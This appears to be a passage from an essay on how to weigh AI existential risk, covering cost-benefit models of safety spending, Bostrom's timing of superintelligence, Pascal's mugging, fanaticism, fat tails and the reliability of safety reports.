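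The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this reasoning to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He claims only that people will give up a lot to avoid risks of this size, not that 4% was the right amount.

In his model, a typical person divides her income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. The risk comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years, and she cares only about her own life. The best share of income to spend on safety, s, satisfies

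s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V,

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk of extinction, and V is the value of her remaining life divided by her consumption. Jones suggests 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V ($10 million ÷ $56,000). Multiplied together, these give 1.8%, so she should spend a little under 2% of her income on safety.

In the fuller version of the model, spending can reduce the 1% risk by at most half, and spending a whole year's GDP would reduce it by a quarter. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. He then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other unknowns. The best share of GDP averaged 8.1%. It was zero in a third of the runs, mainly those in which the risk was low and spending did little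 to reduce it.

These percentages look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years' income, or $88,000 a person at $56,000 a year. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. The cause seems to be that V compares the value of a life with one year's consumption, but the spending lasts ten years. Compared with ten years' consumption, V is 18 instead of 180. With that correction, the best spending is zero in the main example, where the risk is 1%, and most of the simulations would also give zero. The best spending is 8.3% of income for a risk of 5%, and 15.8% for a risk of 10%.

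Large spending could still be worthwhile at a risk of 1% if it worked better than Jones assumes. Spending 1% of GDP a year, which Gilson (2026) puts at more than $310 billion for the United States, would cost each American about $8,500 over ten years. If we value a life at $10 million, that would be worth it if it cut the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points, or about a twelfth of a 1% risk. Nobody has measured whether safety research on that scale would cut the risk by that much.

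*The Economics of p(doom)* reaches the stronger conclusion that, even with a probability as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate, a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the catastrophe. But in this calculation the payment guarantees a good outcome, which no real programme could do.

### The case from ordinary government accounting

Shulman and Thornley ask whether a particular set of precautions is worth its cost, not what the ideal budget would be. They consider disasters that kill at least 5 billion people, and use Ord's estimates for the next century of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. Since such a disaster would kill at least five people in nine, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten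 years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley's list of precautions includes vaccine research, a network to detect new pathogens in waste water, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect these precautions to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion if the benefit comes after ten years and is discounted at 7% a year. Americans already alive would receive about 80% of the benefit. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious figures at each step, and with the figures they find more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

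The weak point is the estimate that the precautions would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. They defend it mainly by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and judge whether the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in one in every thousand. Someone who puts the whole risk for the decade below 0.1% can't accept that estimate. Also, only a small share of the total spending is for AI safety and governance, which might cost up to $10 billion. Most would go on pandemics.

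If reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then spending $10 billion is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by about 1 in 65,000. The median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, or about 1 in 6,400 per decade if spread evenly. If we treat that as the risk of a disaster of the size Shulman and Thornley consider, this sceptic should support the spending if it would remove about a tenth of the risk, which is a demanding but not absurd condition. The worried group's median estimate was 20%, so for them removing less than a thousandth of the risk would be enough.

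### Who counts?

All these calculations leave out people who have not been born. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. If we count only the living, the second war is slightly worse than the first, because it kills 80 million more of the world's 8 billion people. Parfit thought that the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Survivors of the first war could rebuild, and civilisation might last for many millions of years, whereas the second war would end it.

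In 2013, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many future lives extinction could prevent. If Earth can support a billion people at a time and stays habitable for a billion years, there could be 10¹⁶ future lives, more than a million for each person alive now. A 1% chance of extinction would then mean 100 trillion lives lost on average, compared with 80 million if we count only people living today. Someone who thinks that preventing a person from existing harms nobody would use the 80 million figure.

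Public opinion on Parfit's comparison is unsettled. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

Shulman and Thornley think that governments shouldn't base policy on the larger number, because a government that did would cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and voters would remove it. They add that governments would lose little by ignoring this number, since the precautions that do most to prevent extinction also protect people now alive. The main exception is refuges where a few survivors could outlast a catastrophe and rebuild. These would save hardly anyone alive today,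 but if Americans were willing to pay $5 a year each for the sake of future generations, that would raise $1.65 billion a year.

People can also care about extinction without counting future lives. In *The Precipice*, Ord argues that we also have duties to the past, because earlier generations built up a civilisation and passed it on. A person could think it terrible to let that civilisation end without believing that 10¹⁶ possible people have a claim on her.

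### Where the next dollar should go

Even if everyone agreed on the probability and the loss, their product would only measure the size of a danger. A government choosing what to fund also needs to know how much of that danger the next dollar would remove. Two dangers that are equally likely to kill 8 billion people have the same expected loss, but the next dollar might reduce one more than the other.

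| | Danger A | Danger B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk this century | 10% | 0.1% |
| Expected deaths | 800 million | 8 million |
| Risk removed by the next $1 billion | 0.0001 percentage points | 0.001 percentage points |
| Expected lives saved | 8,000 | 80,000 |

Even if danger A is a hundred times as large as danger B, measured by probability times severity, the next billion dollars should go to B if it would save ten times as many people there. This could happen if nobody yet knew how to reduce A, or if governments had already paid for all the cheap precautions against it. A p(doom) of 10% is therefore not enough to show that AI safety deserves more money than asteroid tracking, and a low p(doom) is not enough to show that it deserves less.

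The size of a risk limits what spending can achieve, since nobody can remove more risk than there is. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example in which the largest extinction risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, the next largest is 1 in 10 billion, and the rest are smaller still. Cutting the largest by a tenth would do more for human survival than halving all the others.

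The value of one precaution also depends on which others are in place. In an example from Shulman and Thornley, an engineered germ has a 10% chance of escaping and infecting more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first probability and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other would remove only another quarter of a point. Reducing one danger can also lower the value of guarding against a different one. In research summarised by the American Economic Association, solving climate change makes society somewhat less willing to pay for a defence against asteroids. The researchers conclude that governments need to consider all the possible disasters together instead of one at a time.

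Many organisations skip the multiplication and place dangers on a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised this practice in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), and a small example shows why. Suppose a matrix has one likelihood band below 10% and another from 10% to 50%, and puts anything from 100 to 1,000 deaths in the same severity band. It ranks an 11% chance of 110 deaths above a 9% chance of 990 deaths, because the 11% chance falls in the higher likelihood band, although the expected toll is about 12 deaths for the 11% chance and about 89 for the 9% chance.

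Cox showed that when the rarer dangers are also the more severe ones, decisions based on a risk matrix can be worse than random. Existential risks are an extreme case. If the top severity band is "more than 1,000 deaths", a 1% chance of losing a large ferry goes in the same cell as a 1% chance of human extinction.

### What AI offers in return

AI might also make people much richer and help them live longer. A decision about AI has to account for these gains and the loss from postponing them.

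In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long people should keep using an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times a person's annual consumption. A 1% risk therefore costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so people should keep using the AI. At 2% a year the cost is 12%, and they should stop at once. Jones says he made up both risks as illustrations.

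As people grow richer, life becomes more valuable compared with extra income, so even at a 1% risk they should eventually stop. How soon depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, Jones calculates that people should continue for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If well-being instead has an upper limit, they should stop much sooner. In his main example of this kind, they continue for four and a half years, become 57% richer and accept a 4% chance of extinction. Economists use both assumptions, so people who agree on the size of the risk could still disagree about whether to accept it.

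Longer lives change the result because they don't lose their value in the way that extra income does. If AI could cure diseases and slow ageing, Jones finds, people might reasonably accept much larger risks. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this further. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since about 170,000 people die every day. Suppose people now have 40 years left on average, and successful superintelligence would give them 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the chance that it kills everyone is x, building it raises life expectancy when

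(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

This compares building superintelligence now with never building it. People could also wait while researchers make it safer, though some would die in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many combinations of assumptions. In the cases below, safety work lowers the risk by a tenth each year. The last column applies a discount rate, which makes each year of life count 3% less than the one before.

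| Risk if launched today | Best delay | Best delay with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |

The results can be very sensitive to discounting. If the risk is 50% and safety work achieves nothing, discounting changes the best choice from launching immediately to never launching.

Bostrom also makes short delays look too harmful by assuming, for simplicity, that everyone has a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year until superintelligence arrives. This fits an average of 40 years left to live, but most people die late in life. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.8% of people die each year, a third of the rate he assumes. With that lower rate in his formula, the best delay for a 20% risk and no discounting is about 11 years instead of eight months. The actual best delay would be somewhat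 shorter, because death rates would rise as today's population aged.

Bostrom often favours getting close to superintelligence quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it, because researchers could learn most about safety from the finished system. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Some economists go further and argue that faster development can itself reduce existential risk because it may bring safety sooner, as *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) explains.

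Bostrom counts only people who already exist, and he says that a full judgement would have to consider other things. Including future generations would change the answer. A year's delay loses at most about 62 million lives, the number of people who die in a year. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, the delay has to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save more lives than it loses. If we also count Bostrom's earlier figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, lowering the risk by 1 in 160 million is enough.

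The mathematician Olle Häggström objects more strongly in *full speed ahead*. He reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient chooses whether to have an operation, and a surgeon who operated without asking him would wrong him even if the operation improved his chances. AI companies have not asked the people they may be endangering. On this view, it is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death without their agreement, whatever the product of probability and severity.

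The objection can't apply to every risk. Drivers expose pedestrians to a small chance of death without asking, and few people think this alone makes driving wrong. Most of us accept that risk because it is small, we benefit from roads ourselves, and elected governments set the rules. But a 10% chance of extinction is not small, and the companies creating that risk may gain far more than most of the people who would die. Not everyone would consent to delaying superintelligence either. Bostrom points out that people who are old or seriously ill have more reason to want it soon than people who are young and healthy. But even if a gamble would lengthen the average life, that doesn't give a company the right to take it on everyone's behalf.

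## What if the probability is extremely small?

The precautions in Shulman and Thornley's calculation would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 1,000. The same arithmetic works for much smaller chances if the loss is large enough. With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10,000 lives. Many people suspect that the reasoning fails when the chances are this small, and some dismiss worries about AI as an example of the same mistake.

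### The mugger's offer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, named the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. The name refers to the wager of the 17th-century philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued that any chance of eternal life is worth more than whatever a person gives up by believing in God. Unlike the wager, the mugging doesn't depend on an infinite reward, as the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* points out, so we can't dismiss it as a puzzle about infinity.

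Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, tells the story as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a much larger sum. Pascal refuses. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and offers extra days of happy life instead. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger both has the powers and will keep his word. The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to him, so a promise of 10 quadrillion days would make the exchange exactly fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. The expected gain is

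10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 = 99 happy days,

and Pascal, who believes in maximising expected value, hands over the wallet.

Pascal might have done better to trust the mugger less as the promise grew. He does this with money earlier in the dialogue, when he puts the chance of getting back ten times what he hands over at 1 in 1,000, and the chance of getting back 20,000 livres much lower. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, observes that the mugger doesn't object. If Pascal always lowers the probability in proportion to the promise, he gives the promise of 1,000 quadrillion days a chance of 1 in 1,000 quadrillion. The offer then has an expected value of one day, the same as the wallet, and a larger promise can't raise it.

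Yudkowsky's version makes this reply harder to defend. His mugger wants five dollars and threatens to kill 3^^^^3 people in a simulation. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers:

- 3^3 is 27.
- 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion.
- 3^^^3 is a tower of powers of three, 7.6 trillion layers high.

Yudkowsky's number has one more arrow. One common way to make Occam's razor precise is to halve a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. If another arrow takes ten bits, the probability falls by a factor of about 1,000. But the first extra arrow multiplies the number of victims by about 280 billion, and the next gives the number more digits than there are atoms in the known universe. The mugger can therefore increase the threat much faster than its probability falls. Anyone who thinks the probability falls as fast as the threat grows needs a reason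 other than simplicity.

There are some good reasons not to give the mugger five dollars. One reader of Yudkowsky's post argued that once a number is too large for anyone to check or imagine, a liar could name it as easily as an honest person could. Another asked why paying should make the deaths less likely rather than more likely. *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* (2025) mentions strategic reasons for refusing, and a person known to pay will presumably meet more muggers. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay, but he had no solution. The problem can also arise without a dishonest stranger.

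### Fanaticism

Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2022) describes a donor with $2,000. If she gives it to a malaria charity, she will certainly save one life. If she gives it to research on computers made from positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future, there is a minute chance that her gift will allow infinitely many happy lives. Nobody is trying to trick her, and expected value favours the research however small the chance.

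Fanaticism is the view that this kind of preference is correct even when all the amounts are finite. In Wilkinson's definition, for any probability ε above zero and any guaranteed benefit v, there is some finite benefit V so large that a chance ε of V is better than v for certain. By expected value, V only has to exceed v ÷ ε, so a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of saving more than 10¹⁰⁹ lives would be better than saving a billion people for certain. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, also applies the view to losses, so that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse.

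Most people find this absurd. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. These are mistakes, but they involve chances that matter in ordinary life, so they don't show that people are wrong to ignore a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

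Another objection, from the philosopher Bradley Monton, is that maximising expected value works only in the long run, and nobody lives long enough for such unlikely gambles to succeed. Wilkinson accepts that this argument has some force when people are choosing for themselves. But he replies that huge numbers of people make moral decisions, so even very unlikely gambles will eventually succeed. At the mugger's odds of 1 in 10 quadrillion, if all 8 billion people alive accepted the gamble every day for a thousand years, there would still be about a 75% chance that none of them won.

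### Ignoring the smallest chances

The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to treat very small probabilities as zero, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. Monton (2019) defends this view in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that people who always maximise expected utility will very probably end up needlessly poor and close to death in cases such as Pascal's mugging.

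Wilkinson also describes a more practical argument from the philosopher Nicholas Smith. No one can calculate probabilities with unlimited precision, so any usable rule has to allow a margin of error. Since we may ignore outcomes with zero probability, we should also be allowed to ignore those within the margin of zero. Wilkinson objects that this new rule needs a margin too, so if we may ignore anything below ε, we may ignore anything below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually everything. Smith could answer that a limit can exist without being exact, just as people can be tall even though no exact height marks where tallness starts. But Smith's preferred version still doesn't rule out fanaticism, because it lets the threshold fall below the probability of the least likely outcome whenever the number of outcomes is finite.

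A worse problem with a fixed threshold is that people can describe the same risk in more or less detail. Suppose a bridge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing during a twelve-day festival, and the organisers ignore any probability below one in a million. Twelve days contain about a million seconds, so the chance that the bridge collapses in any particular second is about one in a billion. If the organisers treat a collapse in each second as a separate possibility, every possibility is below their threshold, and they ignore the whole risk even though the bridge is no safer. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that anyone who ignores improbable possibilities will reach conclusions that depend on how the possibilities are divided.

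Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a repair they call tail discounting in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. We put the outcomes in order from worst to best and set aside only the extremes at each end whose combined probability is below the threshold, instead of checking outcomes one at a time. The million collapses are about equally bad, so we count them together, with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

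But the threshold now matters far too much. If a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives falls a trillionth of a percent below it, the rule treats that chance as no better than a chance of creating a single life that falls slightly above it. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a big enough prize can also still outweigh any guaranteed benefit, and accepting that gamble is hardly more sensible than accepting one with a 1 in 100,000 chance. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise method of this kind leads either to similarly fanatical choices or to circular preferences.

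Small risks also add up. If 100,000 laboratories each run a separate one-in-a-million risk of releasing a deadly germ, and each ignores it as too small, the chance of at least one release is about 9.5%. Similarly, a seat belt makes little difference to the risk on any one trip, but people who drive for decades have good reason to wear one. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing a seat belt isn't fanatical, but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of something huge. That seems right, because wearing a belt on every trip substantially lowers a driver's risk over a lifetime, while paying every mugger who offers such a chance will almost certainly just make a person poorer.

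### Putting a ceiling on value

We could also keep the tiny probabilities and deny that value can grow without limit. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of n good lives is

n ÷ (n + 10 billion).

The first life saved is worth about 10⁻¹⁰, each further life is worth slightly less, and their total value can never exceed 1. At odds of 1 in 10 quadrillion, the mugger's offer is therefore worth at most 10⁻¹⁶, however many lives he promises. Saving one person for certain is a million times better.

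This also changes how bad extinction is. By the same formula, 8 billion lives have a value of 0.44 and 10¹⁶ lives have a value of almost exactly 1, so losing the whole of Bostrom's long future would be only about 2.25 times as bad as losing as many people as are alive today. Someone who already thinks future generations shouldn't dominate every decision may welcome this.

However, the value of helping someone now depends on how many other lives there have been. About 100 billion people have already lived. If we include them in n, one more life adds about 1/120 as much value as it would if nobody had lived before. Beckstead and Thomas find this hard to believe, because greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would matter a great deal even if wonderful things had happened long ago in distant galaxies.

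They also use a coin toss to show how cautious a ceiling can make people. With option A, heads gives a person 10 billion years of happy life and tails gives her an hour of misery. With option B, heads gives her 10⁸⁰ happy years and tails gives her an hour and one second of misery. If 10 billion years is close enough to the ceiling, she should choose A, giving up a one-in-two chance of nearly 10⁸⁰ more happy years to avoid a one-in-two chance of one more second of misery.

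A ceiling on total value doesn't stop people from betting on long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians believe that the past was good too, though they can't quite rule out that earlier generations faked the records. If the past was good, the total is near its ceiling, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. If the records are fake, the total is lower, and good deeds can add more. By this theory, the utopians might therefore do better to pass up a policy that helps everyone and choose one that helps only a few people, and only if an absurd conspiracy theory is true.

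### Fifty thousand trades

Beckstead and Thomas use another bargain to show why these difficulties are hard to avoid. A dying woman has a ticket that gives her one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. She accepts, and he offers to multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999 again, so each trade looks excellent.

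| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 6,905 | 10⁶⁹⁰⁵ | 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

After 50,000 trades she will almost certainly die that night. She can respond in three ways, and every theory of how to value risky prospects has to allow one of them:

- **Recklessness:** the last ticket really is better than the first. This is almost the same as fanaticism.
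- **Timidity:** at some point she should refuse a trade, even though it lowers the probability only slightly and the devil could enlarge the prize as much as he liked.
- **Intransitivity:** each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

Intransitivity causes a problem when she has to choose. If she prefers each ticket to the one before it but also prefers the first to the last, she would pay the devil to swap the last ticket for the first and could then begin the trades again. Beckstead and Thomas say little about this option and concentrate on the other two.

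Their best argument against timidity concerns a machine with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000 instead, but within that 10% there would be a 1% chance of the machine failing and saving only 999. That is surely an improvement. He then offers 100,000 lives, or 998 if it fails, and so on, with the same 1% chance of failure each time. After 1,000 improvements, the machine will save 10¹⁰⁰³ lives if it works and nobody if it fails, and the probability of saving anyone has dropped from 10% to 9.9%. A timid theory of this kind implies that the final machine is not better than the original, so anyone who accepts it must deny that at least one of the steps was an improvement, or reject transitivity.

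Recklessness also has strange results. Consider a gamble with a ½ chance of paying 2 units of value, a ¼ chance of 4, a ⅛ chance of 8 and so on forever. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every possible prize is finite. Someone who maximises expected value would therefore swap any prize she won for another ticket. If she and a friend each held a ticket, she would prefer her own unplayed ticket to whatever prize her friend won, even though the tickets were identical. Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar gamble for every reckless theory. They also show, from weak assumptions, that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward, as in Pascal's original wager.

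Wilkinson prefers fanaticism to the alternatives, partly because of an argument about scale. Suppose we prefer a 90% chance of saving two people to saving one person for certain. It would be odd to reverse that preference if both groups were a thousand times larger. But anyone who rejects fanaticism must either reverse some preferences when the stakes are scaled up, or let an arbitrarily small change in probability matter more than an astronomical change in value.

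He also has a more surprising argument about the ancient Indus Valley, a civilisation that historians know little about. Suppose a woman thinks a risky option is no better than a safe one. She cares about the total value of everything that ever happens, and she is very unsure how good or bad life in the Indus Valley was overall. With enough uncertainty of the right kind, the risky option gives her at least as good a chance of reaching any given total, and a better chance of reaching some, so she has to prefer it. But she knows that if archaeologists worked out exactly how good or bad life there was, she would again think the risky option was no better, whatever they found.

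This happens only if the uncertainty is enormous. In Wilkinson's example, if the risky option has a one-in-a-million chance of success and the safe one saves a single life, the spread of her uncertainty must be on the order of a million lives. She could also escape the argument by caring only about the difference her choice makes, though that view has problems too. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023), Tarsney reaches a similar result with fewer assumptions. He argues that nobody can reject fanaticism completely without giving up one of three plausible principles, such as the principle that preferences should never be circular.

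These arguments show that people can't consistently apply the rule "the probability is tiny, so ignore it." They don't imply that Pascal should hand over his wallet, because a fanatic can still think that the mugger is no more likely to deliver if paid than if refused.

### Fat tails

Economists faced a similar problem when they tried to estimate the cost of extreme climate change. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman presented what he called the dismal theorem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Under certain assumptions, the expected loss from a catastrophe is infinite, so society should be willing to give up an unlimited share of its present income to protect the future.

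The result requires a loss with no limit and a fat tail, meaning that probabilities fall only slowly as outcomes become more extreme. Suppose each halving of what people can consume is twice as bad as the one before, so that ten halvings are about a thousand times as bad as one, and the probability of n halvings is proportional to 1 ÷ n³. Twenty halvings are then only eight times less likely than ten, but about a thousand times as bad. If we count outcomes of up to twenty halvings, the expected loss is 65 times as large as if we stop at ten, and it grows without limit as we include worse outcomes. Under a bell curve, the probabilities would fall fast enough to keep the expected loss finite.

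Weitzman thought fat tails were hard to avoid because people never have enough data about extremes. Even if future temperatures follow a bell curve, scientists have to estimate its width from limited evidence. If they allow for the curve being much wider than they think, extreme temperatures become more likely than they would be under any single bell curve.

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who pioneered the modelling of climate policy, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that these conditions hold only in limited cases. The probability distribution must have a fat enough tail, and the harm must grow without bound as consumption falls toward zero. If we set a maximum loss, the expected loss becomes finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works again. People can also learn about a slow danger such as climate change and change course before the worst happens.

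Nordhaus's objection seems correct. If an infinite loss justified unlimited spending on the climate, it would also justify unlimited spending on asteroids and every other danger that might end civilisation, and no society could afford all of these. But nobody has data from which to choose the right limit, and in the example of the halvings, moving it from ten to twenty multiplied the answer by 65. Weitzman took his result as a warning that a cost-benefit analysis of catastrophe may depend mostly on how the analyst treats the very worst cases, not as a reason to spend everything. His warning may apply better to AI than Nordhaus's point about learning does, since people might have much less time to correct a mistake.

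### When the safety report could be wrong

In practice, someone has to calculate these tiny probabilities and may get them wrong. As with the forecaster who doubted her own model, most of the total risk can come from the chance that the calculation is wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg applied this reasoning to scientific safety reports in *Probing the Improbable* (2010).

Their main case was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that CERN opened near Geneva in 2008. Some people feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a hypothetical form of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. People had raised similar fears about a smaller collider at Brookhaven, New York, which opened in 2000. Physicists wrote safety reports for both machines. One of their main arguments was that cosmic rays,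 some with more energy than any collider can produce, have been striking the Earth and other bodies for billions of years without doing such damage.

That argument had a gap, because whatever a cosmic ray creates moves so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, whereas a collider could create something slow enough to stay. In 2008, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano filled it by studying white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes of the dangerous kind. Astronomers can see that many of these stars have survived for a very long time.

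Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Almost all of this comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the physicists refined their calculation and brought the one in a billion down to one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

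A flaw in a probability estimate could be in the theory, in how scientists apply it, or in the calculations. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg give the example of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. The bomb's designers assumed that one form of lithium in it would not contribute to the reaction. It did, and the explosion was more than twice as large as they expected.

Adding an independent second argument lowers the estimated risk more than making the first one more precise. Suppose two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is one in a billion unless both fail, in which case it is 1 in 1,000. If their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in a million, and the total risk falls to about two in a billion. If the second argument has a 10% chance of failing whenever the first one does, perhaps because both rely on the same theory, the total is about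 1 in 10 million. So the work on dense stars was worth doing even for people already convinced by the cosmic-ray argument.

The formula doesn't determine how large the risk is if the argument fails. The 1 in 1,000 in the example was an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Assumed risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
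| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

A critic of the collider could choose the first row and announce an alarming result, but that would prove nothing, because an error in a safety report doesn't show that the machine is dangerous, just as a hole in a proof doesn't show that the theorem is false. To estimate the missing number, we should ask how likely we would have thought a disaster was if nobody had written the report. For a collider, that would depend on whether any well-supported theory predicts a disaster and on how earlier machines behaved.

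Bostrom's mugger uses the same trick. When Pascal doubts him, the mugger reminds Pascal that everyone is fallible. Pascal should doubt that he can tell liars from honest men with an error rate of one in a quadrillion. But even if his judgement is unreliable, he has no evidence that the mugger can grant him extra days of life.

Arguments for danger can be flawed too. Someone who is 60% confident in an argument that the risk from AI is 50%, and would otherwise put it at 1%, should estimate the risk at about 30%.

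### Is concern about AI a Pascal's mugging?

People now use "Pascal's mugging" for almost any argument that combines a low probability with high stakes, a habit that *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* criticizes. In the original story, the mugger had to promise an astronomical reward because Pascal put the chance that he would deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion. Many AI researchers put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5% or 10%. Even the 0.12% that the median sceptic gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration is 12 trillion times as large as Pascal's probability. At those odds, the danger is serious even if we count only the 8 billion people now alive.

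These estimates are hard to trust and may be far too high. But someone who calls concern about AI a case of Pascal's mugging is claiming that the risk is minute, and needs evidence for that claim, which the size of the stakes doesn't provide.

It is fairer to compare what one person can do. Suppose a $1 billion research programme would lower the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, and every dollar contributes equally. A $1,000 donation would lower the risk by 1 in 10 billion, which would save 0.8 lives on average if we count only people alive today. Wilkinson quotes a cost of $3,710 per child's life saved by malaria nets in 2019, so the same donation would save about 0.27 lives if it went to nets. If the research programme were ten times less effective, the nets would be the better choice. Either way, a donation to AI research would almost certainly not affect whether humanity goes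 extinct.

Voters are in a similar position. Suppose a million people vote in an election between two candidates, and one candidate's share is equally likely to be anything from 45% to 55%. There are about 100,000 possible totals, so one vote has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the result. If the better candidate's policies would be worth $100 to each of 2 million residents, a vote for that candidate is worth $2,000 on average. Few people would say that a voter who reasons this way has been tricked.

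The voter's chance is small because she shares the decision with a million others, and together they are certain to choose somebody. If a million people each paid Bostrom's mugger, the chance that any of them would be rewarded would still be at most about 1 in 10 billion. So it helps to ask what everyone's contributions would achieve together. In the research example, the whole programme would reduce the risk by 1 in 10,000. That is much less certain than an election result but far more likely than a reward from the mugger. A government that could fund the whole programme would base its decision on that 1 in 10,000 rather than the donor's 1 in 10 billion. Fanaticism is therefore more of a problem for individual donors than for governments.

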